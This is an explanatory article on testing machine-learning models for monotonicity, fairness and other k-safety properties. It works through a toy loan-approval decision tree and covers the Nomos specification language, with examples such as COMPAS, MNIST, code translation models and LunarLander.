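# Testing learned models for monotonicity and other k-safety properties

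## How testing a learned model differs from unit testing code

Monotonicity testing can check a machine-learning model when nobody has a list of right answers for it. It relies on how the answers should relate to one another, which people often do know. Suppose a bank uses a trained model to set the size of its loans. Nobody at the bank can name the right loan for every possible applicant, but nearly everyone there would agree that a higher income should not lead to a smaller loan, so a tester can look for cases where it does.

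To test whether a model that evaluates applicants is monotone, a tester has to run it on two applicants and compare the results. Monotonicity is therefore a k-safety property, meaning that a tester can refute it by showing at most k runs (here, two). Programmers tested ordinary code for such properties before anyone tested learned models for them, and most of the methods for models are adapted from theirs. Some adaptation is necessary because unit tests, the most familiar kind of test, rely on several things that a learned model does not provide.

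### The loan model

A trained model is a function, which Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) write in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* as M: X₁ × … × Xₙ → Y. Each Xᵢ is the set of values that one feature can take, such as an applicant's income, and Y is the set of classes that the model can predict. The feature values and the classes each have an order. For loans, the classes are ordered no < low < medium < high, so one predicted loan can be called smaller than another. Training picks M using rows whose class people already know. After that, M stays fixed and assigns a class to any applicant, including applicants unlike anyone in the training data.

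Sharma and Wehrheim illustrate this with a toy data set of five applicants. Income is in thousands of dollars, and "contract" is the length of the applicant's current contract.

| Income | Children | Contract | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0 | 1 | 20 | high |
| 25.0 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 17.8 | 3 | 5 | no |
| 25.5 | 2 | 15 | medium |
| 39.0 | 0 | 11 | medium |

A decision tree is a model that reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Training on these rows could yield a tree that ignores children, asks whether the contract is under 10, and then asks about income. For contracts under 10 it predicts "no" below an income of 30 and "high" from 30 upwards. For contracts of 10 or more it predicts "medium" below an income of 50 and "high" from 50 upwards. Laid out as a grid:

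| | Income under 30 | Income 30 to under 50 | Income 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract under 10 | no | high | high |
| Contract 10 or more | medium | medium | high |

The tree gets all five training rows right. Along each line of the grid, where the contract is fixed, the loan never shrinks as income grows. But in the middle column, an applicant with an income of 30 gets "high" with a contract of 9 and "medium" with a contract of 10.

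This oddity also makes the question about income harder to answer. Someone earning 40 with a contract of 10 gets a smaller loan than someone earning 30 with a contract of 9. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the bank meant to compare all applicants by income (strong monotonicity) or only those who are otherwise alike (weak monotonicity).

Anyone can spot all this by eye because the tree has only four rules. A neural network with millions of weights can't be checked that way, and a bank that rents its model from a vendor may not be able to look inside it at all. Testers therefore often treat the model as a black box. They submit an applicant and read the prediction, either because they can't see the model's inner workings or because they choose not to use them. Sharma and Wehrheim choose this approach mainly for generality, since a test that only queries the model works equally well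 on a neural network, a random forest or a support vector machine.

### What a unit test takes for granted

A unit test runs a small piece of code on one input and compares the result with an expected output worked out beforehand. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, the function should return position 6. The tester knows what the function is for, so they can work out this answer by counting along the list.

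An oracle is whatever testers use to tell whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* recounts the textbook view, in which the oracle is the expected result. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the "oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Ordinary software has this problem too, but it is worse for learned models.

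One reason is that nobody wrote the model's rules, so a tester can't ask an author what a rule was supposed to be. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that a neural network learns its rules from data, and that its developers influence them only indirectly, through the training data, the features and the architecture. In the loan tree, for example, no one at the bank decided that a short contract and an income of 30 should earn a "high" loan, and none of the five training rows has a contract under 10 together with an income of 30 or more.

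There is usually no expected output for a new applicant. Only some rows have labels, and getting more is slow. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, report that companies often pay outside firms to label data manually, which can be expensive, and that the work often requires specialist knowledge. In practice, the data serves as the oracle. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that data can misrepresent the problem, so a bug-free learning algorithm can still produce a model that behaves incorrectly.

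*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) still calls this problem a central challenge for machine-learning components. The paper avoids the problem because its test questions concern formal decision models, for which a model checker (a program that verifies such models exhaustively) can compute exact answers. A lender needs a learned model because it has no program that computes the correct loan.

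Suppose the bank does have a label and the model's prediction differs from it. In a unit test that would be a bug. For a learned model it may be nothing of the kind, since Zhang and colleagues define correctness as a probability:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from future data,

where h(x) is the model's prediction and c(x) the true label. A model with E(h) = 0.95 may be perfectly acceptable, and it gets one case in twenty wrong. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) accordingly warns that one or a few incorrect results do not necessarily indicate a bug. A team that refused to release a credit model until every labelled case passed would never release one.

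Code coverage is also less informative for neural networks than for ordinary programs. Programmers judge a set of tests partly by the share of lines or branches it executes, because a test cannot reveal a bug in code it never runs. But a neural network runs the same code on nearly every input. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test.

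Despite nearly a decade of refinements, no measure does for networks what branch coverage does for code. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) found flaws in a leading one, NLC, which scores how widely the neurons' outputs spread. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, at +5 and −5, reduces the variance to 62.5, so more testing has lowered the score. NLC's designers had suggested ignoring any test that fails to raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues measured drops of up to 10.42% from reordering alone. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't tell from the score when to stop.

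Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Antidote or Placebo?* that inputs that made language models err added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. The coverage measures were better at tracking how varied a test suite was, in 26 of 33 configurations by one definition of variety and 30 by another, which is useful to know but does not show that the suite finds faults.

The loan tree has real branches, but branch coverage still misses its fault. Four applicants are enough to visit all four leaves, and each prediction might look sensible on its own. The fault is in how the predictions at two leaves compare, which branch coverage doesn't measure.

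Repairing a learned model also differs from repairing code. The binary search that Chen and colleagues present skips an element because it starts at mid+2 instead of mid+1 when it moves to the upper half of the list. A programmer can fix it by changing one character. The code that evaluates the loan tree has no faulty line to correct. Zhang and colleagues list the data, the learning program and the underlying framework as possible sources of a fault, and they say low accuracy typically results from several of these together. Because the loan tree has only four leaves, someone could overwrite the offending one by hand. With a large network, the realistic option is to change the training data or procedure and train again, which may change predictions for applicants unrelated to the complaint.

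### Why a good accuracy score does not settle the matter

The standard check in machine learning is to hold back some labelled rows and measure the fraction the model predicts correctly. Over m test rows, the score is (1/m) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ], where each term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. This is a sensible estimate of E(h), but it scores each row separately, and the bank's question is about pairs of rows.

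The loan tree gets all five rows right, and the rows are consistent with the bank's expectations, since the loan never falls when they are sorted by contract length or by income. Yet the tree can give an applicant a smaller loan when their contract goes from 9 to 10. A test set exposes this only if it contains a suitable applicant from the region where the tree is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues note that test data usually does not fully represent future data.

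Pei and colleagues give a more alarming case from Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving platform. The network correctly steered left on one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same image, so its correct answer on the first was no evidence about the second.

A model can also pass a property test and still be useless. One that rejects every applicant never gives a higher earner a smaller loan, so it passes the bank's test. Checking a property therefore supplements an accuracy score but cannot replace it.

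### Testing without expected outputs

Software engineers have long had ways to test code whose exact output they cannot specify, and three of these recur throughout work on learned models.

The oldest is to state conditions. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), set out axioms and rules of inference for proving facts about programs. The basic statement has the form "if P is true before the program runs, then R is true when it finishes". P is the precondition and R the postcondition. Meyer, in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), offered guidelines for building reliable object-oriented software around the idea of a contract. As the course notes *Design by Contract* explain, the calling code has to meet the precondition, and in return the routine has to deliver the postcondition. For a square-root routine that takes x and returns r, the contract could be:

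```
precondition:   x >= 0
postcondition:  r >= 0 and r * r == x, up to rounding
```

A precondition and a postcondition can specify the square-root routine without listing the square root of any number. Someone testing a learned model likewise needs a specification that doesn't list the correct outputs. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) defines a property as a precondition and a postcondition that can each cover several runs of the model. In the loan example, the precondition is that two applicants are alike except that the second earns more, and the postcondition is that the second does not get a smaller loan.

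A property still needs inputs to try it on, and property-based testing generates them. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced a tool for the programming language Haskell in which the programmer writes a law and the tool checks it on random inputs, 100 of them by default. Two laws about reversing lists, where ++ joins one list to another:

```
reverse (reverse xs) == xs
reverse (xs ++ ys)   == reverse ys ++ reverse xs
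```

Claessen and Hughes also give an example in which the programmer gets the second law wrong, writing xs before ys on the right-hand side. The tool refutes this version on the first test and prints the lists that violate it, [2] and [−2, 1]. Sharma and Wehrheim used Hypothesis, a similar tool for Python, as a baseline in their experiments on learned models.

Random inputs rarely meet a restrictive precondition. QuickCheck discards inputs that fail a law's precondition and draws new ones, giving up after 1,000 candidates by default. Claessen and Hughes tried this on a law about inserting a number into a sorted list. In one run all 100 tests passed, but only 19 used a list with more than one element, because a long random list is rarely sorted. Two random loan applicants are likewise rarely identical in everything but income, so a tester does better to draw one applicant at random and make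 the second by raising the first one's income.

The central idea of metamorphic testing is to make a second input from the first. Chen and colleagues complained that testers learn nothing more from a test once it has passed. Their faulty binary search passes the test above, returning position 6 for 25. From that result, the tester can work out that 25's neighbours in the sorted list, 18 and 40, must be at positions 5 and 7. Searching for those two numbers exposes the bug, because the function skips over 18, runs past 40, and reports both as missing.

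The method is more valuable where even the first answer is hard to check. Few people can verify the shortest route through a large network of two-way roads, but anyone can run the program in both directions:

```
d1 = shortest_distance(a, c)
d2 = shortest_distance(c, a)    # must equal d1
```

Christakis and colleagues give an example closer in form to the loan question, in which loosening a database query's conditions must not reduce the number of results. Here too, the tester needs to know only which way the output may move.

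Barr and colleagues class such relations as partial oracles. The two distances can agree and both be wrong, and if they disagree, the tester learns that at least one is wrong but not which. Likewise, if the bank is right that a longer contract should never reduce a loan, then either the loan tree's "high" at contract 9 or its "medium" at contract 10 is a mistake, but the pair alone does not show which. Still, the violation is firmer evidence of a fault than an ordinary misprediction, because the bank stated this rule without exceptions, while a model with 95% accuracy is allowed some wrong loans.

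### What carries over from unit testing

The tester still runs concrete inputs through the actual program. A violation in the loan tree consists of two applicants, (income 30, contract 9) and (income 30, contract 10), and anyone with access to the model can resubmit them and get the same two answers. Sharma and Wehrheim observe that none of the testing methods they compare produces false positives, because each method runs the model on a pair before reporting it. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, describe false alarms as prevalent in machine-learning testing generally and attribute them to unreliable oracles. Testing a property requires no labels, so it avoids that source of error, but a bank that writes down the wrong rule will still get false alarms.

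Replaying a failure requires the same trained model, and the same random seed if the run involves randomness. After retraining, the failing pair of inputs becomes a regression test, an old failure that programmers rerun to make sure it has not come back. When a tester sees only inputs and outputs, the distinction between code and model can disappear. *Property-Driven Testing of Black-Box Functions* (Sharma, Melnikov and colleagues, 2022) applies one method to both hand-written numerical functions and learned regression models, and calls it unit testing in both cases.

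## Properties that compare several runs of a model

The bank's rule that a higher income should not lead to a smaller loan has the same logical form as most of the requirements that people test learned models for:

```
for all inputs x1, ..., xk:
    if    pre(x1, ..., xk)
    then  post(x1, ..., xk, M(x1), ..., M(xk))
```

M is the model under test. The precondition, pre, concerns only the inputs. The postcondition, post, concerns the outputs and may also involve the inputs. In the bank's rule, k is 2 and post is M(x1) ≤ M(x2). When k is 1, the form is an ordinary contract for a single run, like the square-root routine's.

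Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use much the same form for neural networks. One of their examples, Lipschitz continuity, shows why post has to be able to mention the inputs. It limits how fast a model's output can change:

‖M(x1) − M(x2)‖ ≤ K · ‖x1 − x2‖

The double bars denote distance. With K = 2, inputs 0.1 apart may have outputs up to 0.2 apart, and inputs 1 apart may have outputs up to 2 apart. Checking whether two outputs are close enough therefore requires knowing both inputs.

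### What counts as a refutation

The theory behind these properties comes from computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by the set of all its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states in one execution. An observer can check a trace property, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", on each execution separately. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of traces. One example is that the mean response time over all executions must stay below one second, which allows a slow execution if enough others are fast.

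A trained model has simple traces. Each run consists of an input x and the prediction M(x), and the system is the set of all such pairs.

A trace property is a safety property if every violation contains a "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. For example, a network write after a file read can be a bad thing because the write can't be undone. Clarkson and Schneider generalise this definition by letting the bad thing be a finite set of traces. A property is k-safety if the bad thing never needs more than k traces, so 1-safety is ordinary safety. Their work extends Terauchi and Aiken's informal description of 2-safety as a property that two finite traces can refute.

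For a learned model, the bad thing is a violation of the property. The loan tree's predictions for an income of 30 with contracts of 9 and 10 disprove the claim that a longer contract never shrinks the loan, whatever the tree predicts for other applicants. Likewise, if any property in the common form is false, some inputs x1, …, xk meet pre and break post, and running the model on them refutes the property in at most k runs.

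Some safety hyperproperties have no fixed limit on the number of executions needed to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its executions. Showing a violation can take up to k executions, each outputting a different share. If the requirement covers secrets with any number of shares, every violation can still be shown with finitely many executions, but no single k is enough for all of them.

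They also prove that a k-safety property of one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. Solver-based checks rely on this result. Another of their theorems implies that a system that satisfies a safety hyperproperty will not violate it if some of its runs are removed. For example, a loan model that is monotone for all applicants is still monotone if the bank uses it only for applicants under 40.

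### Weak, strong and group monotonicity

Sharma and Wehrheim define several versions of monotonicity. All of them compare two inputs, x and x′, and have the same postcondition, M(x) ≤ M(x′), but their preconditions differ. In the preconditions, xᵢ is the value of feature i, and F is a set of features.

| Version | Precondition |
|---|---|
| Weak, in feature i | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j |
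| Strong, in feature i | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ |
| Weak group, in F | xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ for every j in F, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j outside F |
| Strong group, in F | xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ for every j in F |

A looser precondition covers more pairs, so the property is harder to satisfy. Suppose applicants have three features, including income, with ten possible values each. There are 45 ways to pick a lower and a higher income. Weak monotonicity in income requires the two applicants to match on the other two features, which can be set in 100 ways, so it covers 4,500 pairs. Strong monotonicity lets those features differ too, so it covers 450,000 pairs, not counting applicants with equal incomes.

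Strong monotonicity allows the prediction to stay the same when a feature increases. For example, a model that gives everyone the same loan is strongly monotone in every feature. Sharma and Wehrheim note that "monotonicity" in the literature most often means weak monotonicity.

Strong monotonicity in one feature is a severe requirement because it forces the model to ignore every other feature. Suppose two applicants x and x′ have the same income, which is feature i. Since xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, the property requires M(x) ≤ M(x′). Since x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ, it also requires M(x′) ≤ M(x), so both applicants must get the same loan, whatever their contract or family. The model must therefore have the form M(x) = g(xᵢ), where g is a function that never decreases. The loan tree violates the property, because at an income of 40 it predicts "high" with a contract of 9 and "medium" with a contract of 10.

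If the bank asked for strong monotonicity in both income and contract length, the loan would have to depend on income alone and also on contract length alone. When every combination of the two can occur, only a model that gives everyone the same loan satisfies both requirements.

The strong version is easy to write down by accident. Boetius and Leue formalise global monotonicity by comparing the two inputs on feature i and leaving all the other features free. (They require that the output not rise, but the same argument applies.) A network can satisfy this formula only if that output depends on no feature other than i, which is unlikely to be what anyone wants in medicine or aviation, the applications they mention. Requiring the other features to be equal would give the weak version. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), instead define monotonicity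 with an order on whole inputs, and they explain it with two loan applicants who differ in income, "all else being equal".

Strong group monotonicity is less restrictive because F can contain several features. The same two-way argument shows that the prediction can depend only on the features in F. If F consists of income and contract length, both can affect the loan, but the number of children can't. Sharma and Wehrheim consider this case practically relevant and place it between the strong and weak single-feature versions. Strong monotonicity in one feature implies strong group monotonicity in any F that contains it. Strong group monotonicity in F implies weak group monotonicity in F, which implies weak monotonicity in each feature of F.

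The last of these implications also holds in reverse, so a model that is weakly monotone in each feature of F is weakly monotone in F as a group. To see this, number the features in F from 1 to m, and suppose x′ is at least as high as x on all of them and equal to x on the rest. Starting from x, switch to the values of x′ one feature at a time:

```
x  = (x1,  x2,  ..., xm,  rest)
     (x'1, x2,  ..., xm,  rest)
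     (x'1, x'2, ..., xm,  rest)
     ...
x' = (x'1, x'2, ..., x'm, rest)
```

Each line raises at most one feature of the line above it. Weak monotonicity in that feature means the prediction does not fall from one line to the next, so M(x) ≤ M(x′) over all m steps.

Testers can use this chain to locate a fault. The loan tree gives "high" to an applicant with an income of 35 and a contract of 9, but only "medium" to one with an income of 40 and a contract of 10, which violates weak group monotonicity in income and contract. A tester can then query the applicant in between, with an income of 40 and a contract of 9. The tree still gives "high", so the longer contract caused the drop. With m features, a tester needs at most m − 1 extra queries to reduce a group violation to a violation in one feature.

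The argument assumes that the intermediate inputs are valid. They always are under Sharma and Wehrheim's definitions, which cover every combination of feature values, but real data often has constraints. Suppose the model takes both monthly and yearly income, and the bank rejects any form on which the yearly figure is not twelve times the monthly one. Then no two valid forms differ in just one of these features, so there are no pairs to compare and every model is weakly monotone in each of them, even one that offers smaller loans as income grows. That model violates only the group property, which compares forms on which both figures rise together.

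A tester can sometimes avoid impossible inputs by raising the features in a different order. For example, an applicant's years with their current employer cannot exceed their total years of work. Suppose the tester wants to go from 2 years with the employer out of 3 years of work to 5 out of 6. Raising the years with the employer first gives 5 out of 3, which is impossible, but raising the total first gives 2 out of 6, which is possible.

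### How many runs a violation takes

In an early classification of neural-network specifications, Seshia and colleagues counted robustness around one fixed input as a trace property. They classed robustness over all inputs, monotonicity and invariance (giving the same answer to inputs that mean the same thing) as hyperproperties. All of these are 2-safety properties, so in theory they are not much harder to test or verify than ordinary safety properties. Some properties compare more than two runs, such as a property of a moon-landing game that Christakis and colleagues check with 20.

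| Property | k | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dog is an animal | 1 | none | if M(x) includes "dog", it includes "animal" |
| Local robustness at x₀, whose class is c | 1 | ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε | M(x) = c |
| Weak monotonicity in i | 2 | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, all other features equal | M(x) ≤ M(x′) |
| Individual fairness for s | 2 | xₛ ≠ x′ₛ, all other features equal | M(x) = M(x′) |
| Global robustness | 2 | ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε | −δ ≤ M(x) − M(x′) ≤ δ |
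| Transitivity of a comparison | 3 | x = (a, b), x′ = (b, c), x″ = (a, c) | if M(x) and M(x′) are both "first", so is M(x″) |

The dog example comes from *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021), which presents a testing tool. The model is a multilabel classifier, which outputs a separate yes or no for each of several labels. If it labels something a dog but not an animal, that one run violates the property, whatever the thing really is. Christakis and colleagues give another one-run property, that a person with no income should not get a loan.

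Checking robustness can take one run of the model or two. Local robustness concerns small changes to one known input x₀, such as a particular photograph. Boetius and Leue point out that the class of x₀ is already known, so a tester can judge a changed version by running the model on it once. Global robustness concerns any two similar inputs, and a tester needs two runs because neither output is wrong except by comparison with the other. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should not lead to drastically different control actions. Their definition, like the table's, limits how much a numerical output can change. Requiring the same class for every pair of nearby inputs would generally force the model to give every input the same class, a problem that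 proofs of global robustness have to work around.

*MLCheck* defines a model as individually fair if changing only one sensitive feature, such as sex, never changes the prediction. This property is closely related to weak monotonicity. For any ordering of the sensitive feature's values, the model is individually fair exactly when its prediction neither falls nor rises as that feature increases with the other features fixed. The loan tree is individually fair with respect to children because it does not use that feature.

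Boetius and Leue state a similar property, dependency fairness, over as many inputs as the sensitive feature has values. If the feature has ten values, the model must give the same class to ten versions of the same person, one for each value. As long as the model always names a single class, this is 2-safety rather than 10-safety, because if the ten predictions are not all the same, two of them differ, and those two are already a violation. A tester can therefore look for pairs.

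Boetius and Leue themselves consider dependency fairness overly simplistic, because developers can satisfy it just by withholding the sensitive feature from the model. The model may still treat groups differently if another feature, such as a postcode, carries much of the same information. Individual fairness has the same weakness, so satisfying either property is weak evidence that a lender treats people fairly. A violation is more informative, because it shows that the sensitive feature itself changed somebody's result.

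A two-run property can also relate inputs by reordering, rather than by size or similarity. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a function as permutation invariant if reordering its inputs never changes its output: f(x) = f(π(x)) for every input x and every reordering π. A model that estimates the total risk of a list of loans should have this property, and it doesn't if any two orderings of the same list get different estimates.

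Testing for transitivity takes three runs of a model. *SortNet* (2023) describes a neural network that learns to rank things by comparing two at a time. It gives one score to "the first ranks higher" and another to "the second ranks higher", and the larger score decides the order. A ranking makes sense only if a beats c whenever a beats b and b beats c. The network learns from separate pairs, and the paper acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee transitivity, although in its experiments the network learned it easily when the training data supported it. A typical violation is a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Any two of these results are consistent with a valid ranking, so detecting the cycle requires all three.

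A comparison should also be antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two items reverses the answer, and two runs are enough to refute this. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) explains that designers can build antisymmetry into any such network, although the network must then run twice per comparison and still has to learn transitivity. A tester of a network with that design can skip antisymmetry and concentrate on testing triples for transitivity. Human programmers also get comparisons wrong. *Static and Dynamic Verification of Relational Properties on Self-Composed C Code* (2018) checks antisymmetry and transitivity on flawed and corrected comparison functions inspired by questions on the programming site Stack Overflow.

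### Requirements that no fixed number of runs can refute

Accuracy does not fit the common form, even when the tester has labels. A handful of wrong predictions cannot refute a requirement of 95% accuracy, since the model may be right about nearly everyone else. Clarkson and Schneider's requirement on mean response time does not fit either, because enough fast executions could bring the mean back down, however slow the earlier ones were. They point out that a limit on the maximum response time in each execution would be a safety property, and one slow execution would refute it. A bank can similarly replace a requirement about averages with a rule that has no exceptions, if it can find one it really believes in.

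Demographic parity is a fairness requirement of the same statistical kind. It requires the probability of each outcome to be the same for every group:

Pr[M(x) = loan | x is a man] = Pr[M(x) = loan | x is a woman]

Demographic parity and individual fairness don't imply each other. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group earns above 50 while the rest earn below it. A model that lends only to the men who earn above 50 and the women who earn below it satisfies demographic parity exactly, because half of each group gets a loan. But it isn't individually fair, because all 200 applicants would have got the opposite decision if their sex were different. A model that ignores sex and lends to anyone who earns above 50 is individually fair, but it violates demographic parity when a larger share of men than women earns that much.

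Individual fairness, as *MLCheck* defines it, involves no probabilities, and two runs can refute it. Demographic parity is a probabilistic hyperproperty, which is how Seshia and colleagues classify fairness. A tester can check demographic parity on a sample of applicants, but the result is an estimate with a margin of error. *MLCheck* handles only non-stochastic properties, so it does not cover demographic parity.

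Requirements that something must exist cause a different difficulty. A bank might promise that every applicant it turns down could have got a loan with a different contract length and everything else unchanged:

```
for all x with M(x) = no:
    there is an x' that differs from x only in contract, with M(x') > no
```

The loan tree keeps this promise, because it predicts at least "medium" for anyone with a contract of 10 or more. But if a black-box model turns down the same applicant at a thousand different contract lengths, the tester still hasn't refuted the promise, because the next length might succeed. Deleting runs can also break the promise, which is another reason it is not a safety hyperproperty. If the bank stops taking applications with contracts of 10 or more, the tree's remaining predictions break the promise, even though none of them has changed.

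A tester can refute the promise that every applicant will be accepted at some contract length if they can try every length. If lengths are whole numbers from 0 to 40, then 41 rejections of the same applicant, one at each length, refute the promise, so it is a 41-safety property. If length can be any real number, no finite number of runs can refute the promise, so it is not a k-safety property for any k.

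Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, study a more elaborate promise about hiring, that any applicant who doesn't get an offer must know of some attribute values with which they would have got one. Stating such requirements takes a logic that can combine "for all" and "there exists". *Formalization of security* (2026) surveys several such logics, including one for "for all there exists" properties, but finds that relatively few machine-checked formalisations deal with hyperproperties. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can decide their requirements for any system with finitely many states. The algorithm needs a complete description of the system, which a tester who can only query the model does not have.

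## Written specifications that run as tests

To test a k-safety property, a programmer has to produce suitable inputs, run the model on them and compare the results. Christakis and colleagues designed a small language, Nomos, for specifying these steps. A tool then turns the specification into a Python program that tests the model. Nomos users can specify their own properties, whereas earlier tools tested particular ones, such as fairness or monotonicity.

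### A specification line by line

One of their examples uses COMPAS, a data set for predicting how likely criminals are to reoffend. The model predicts a low, medium or high risk, written as 0, 1 or 2. If a criminal has committed more felonies, the predicted risk should not be lower, which is weak monotonicity in the number of felonies. With more readable variable names, the specification is:

```
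input a;
var n := getFeat(a, 1);
var m := n + randInt(1, 10);
var b := setFeat(a, 1, m);
requires m <= 20;
output risk_a;
output risk_b;
{
    risk_a = predict(a)
    risk_b = predict(b)
}
ensures risk_a <= risk_b;
```

The `input` line declares a criminal, which the test program picks at random from the test set. The three `var` lines create a second one. `getFeat` reads feature 1, the number of felonies. `randInt` picks a number from 1 to 10 to add to it, and `setFeat` copies the first criminal but replaces the number of felonies with the new total.

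The `requires` line is the precondition, which keeps the number of felonies within a sensible limit. The `output` lines name the two predictions, and the ordinary Python code in braces gets them from the model. The `ensures` line is the postcondition. A specification can have several `requires` or `ensures` lines, all of which must hold.

The `var` lines guarantee the usual precondition of weak monotonicity, so it does not appear after `requires`. This avoids the wasted test cases that Claessen and Hughes ran into with sorted lists.

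In exchange, the user decides which pairs the program can try. Here the second criminal in a pair can have at most 10 more felonies than the first. This limit loses nothing in principle, because if the predicted risk is lower at 15 felonies than at 2, it must fall on at least one of the single steps in between. A more serious restriction is that the first criminal always comes from the test set. If the model makes errors only for people unlike anyone in that set, the program may never detect them.

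### The generated test program

In outline, the tool turns the specification into this loop:

```
while budget > 0:
    a = random row of the test set
    m = felonies of a + random whole number from 1 to 10
    b = copy of a with m felonies
    if m > 20: start the loop again
    if predict(a) > predict(b): record the violation
    budget = budget - 1
```

Discarded pairs don't count toward the budget, so a budget of 5,000 means 5,000 pairs that meet the precondition. For a criminal with 15 felonies, half of the possible increases fail the precondition. When the program draws one of these, it discards the pair, draws a new criminal and tries again. Unlike QuickCheck, the loop that Christakis and colleagues print has no limit on discards, so it would run forever if no input could meet the precondition.

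The program also removes duplicates by counting violations with the same hash once. The hash is a short fingerprint of the random choices that produced the inputs, which in this example are the row the program picked and the number it added. Hashing these choices is easier than comparing the inputs themselves, which can be complicated objects such as the state of a game.

The same criminal with 3 and with 4 extra felonies still counts as two violations, because the inputs differ. One row of the test set can therefore contribute up to ten violations, so a high count does not necessarily mean that the model has many separate faults.

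A programmer could write such a loop by hand, but it would be longer than the specification. The generated programs were 5.2 to 6.3 times as long as the specifications, not counting spaces.

### Blurred images, longer reviews and merged programs

Users can add their own Python functions to Nomos, so a property can involve changes other than an increase in one feature, such as blurring an image, which may change every pixel. For MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, Christakis and colleagues require that if the model classifies a blurred image correctly, it also classifies the sharp original correctly. The postcondition is `d2 == v1 ==> d1 == v1`, where `v1` is the correct digit and `d1` and `d2` are the predictions for the sharp and blurred images. Unlike the felony property, this one needs labels. It is violated only when the model gets the blurred image right and the sharp one wrong,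 so a model that gets both wrong passes.

Their specification for hotel reviews takes two reviews and makes a third by adding the second's negative comments to the first. The model should not detect a more positive sentiment in the third review than in the first. The specification involves three reviews, but the model runs only on the first and third, so this is a 2-safety property.

In *Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models*, Eniser, Wüstholz and Christakis (2023) extended Nomos to models that translate programs between programming languages. Some of their properties need three runs. To test one of them, the tester merges two functions into a third, which has the parameters of both plus a Boolean that selects which to execute. If the translations of the original functions have 2 and 3 parameters, the translation of the merged function should have 6. Any two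 of these numbers are compatible with a correct translator, so the tester needs all three to find a violation.

They also give a good reason to prefer a property over several runs even where a simpler one exists. The simpler property requires a program's translation to compile whenever the program does, but failure may be unavoidable if the program uses a library function that has no counterpart in the other language. Their two-run version renames a parameter and requires that either both translations compile or neither does. If only one compiles, the model has handled one of two equivalent programs worse than the other, and a missing library function doesn't explain the difference because it would affect both.

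Eniser and colleagues tested four models with 38 properties, using 545 programs. They found violations of 27 to 37 properties, depending on the model and the target language. When they let the models produce three candidate translations per program and counted a violation only if every combination of candidates broke the property, the range fell to 20–31.

Some of these properties may be stricter than a user would want. To test one of them, a conditional that doesn't affect the result is added to a function, and the new translation must contain more conditionals than the old one. A translator that left out the added conditional would violate this property even if its code worked. StarCoder, the only general-purpose model of the four, failed 86% of these tests. It failed only 8% of the tests that made the same change but compared what the translated functions returned.

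### Twenty games of LunarLander

In the game LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land on uneven ground. The model under test is a policy, which chooses the spacecraft's action at every step. Enişer (2025) explains in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* that a crash alone is poor evidence of a fault in the policy, because a crash may be unavoidable from some starting positions. But if the policy lands safely from a harder start, it should be able to land safely from an easier one too. Lowering the ground makes the game easier because it gives the spacecraft more time.

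Chance complicates the comparison, because firing an engine has a partly random effect. The specification therefore plays ten games from each start and compares the numbers of wins:

```
for _ in range(10):
    seed = randInt(0, MAX_INT)
    wins_hard += play(hard, seed)
    wins_easy += play(easy, seed)
```

The postcondition is `wins_hard <= wins_easy`. A seed is a number that determines all the random events in a game, so the same start and seed always give the same game (as long as the policy itself isn't random). If M(s, r) is 1 when the policy lands from start s with seed r, and 0 when it doesn't, the property is:

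Σ M(hard, rᵢ) ≤ Σ M(easy, rᵢ), for seeds r₁ to r₁₀

This is the common form with k = 20, where each run of M is a whole game and may call the policy many times.

The specification uses each seed for both the easier and the harder game so that the easier one doesn't get worse luck. Suppose a policy wins exactly half of its games from either start, and the specification instead used 20 separate seeds, 10 for each start. The two totals would be equal with probability C(20, 10)/2²⁰, or about 18%. The harder start would come out ahead in half of the remaining cases, so about 41% of tests would falsely report a violation.

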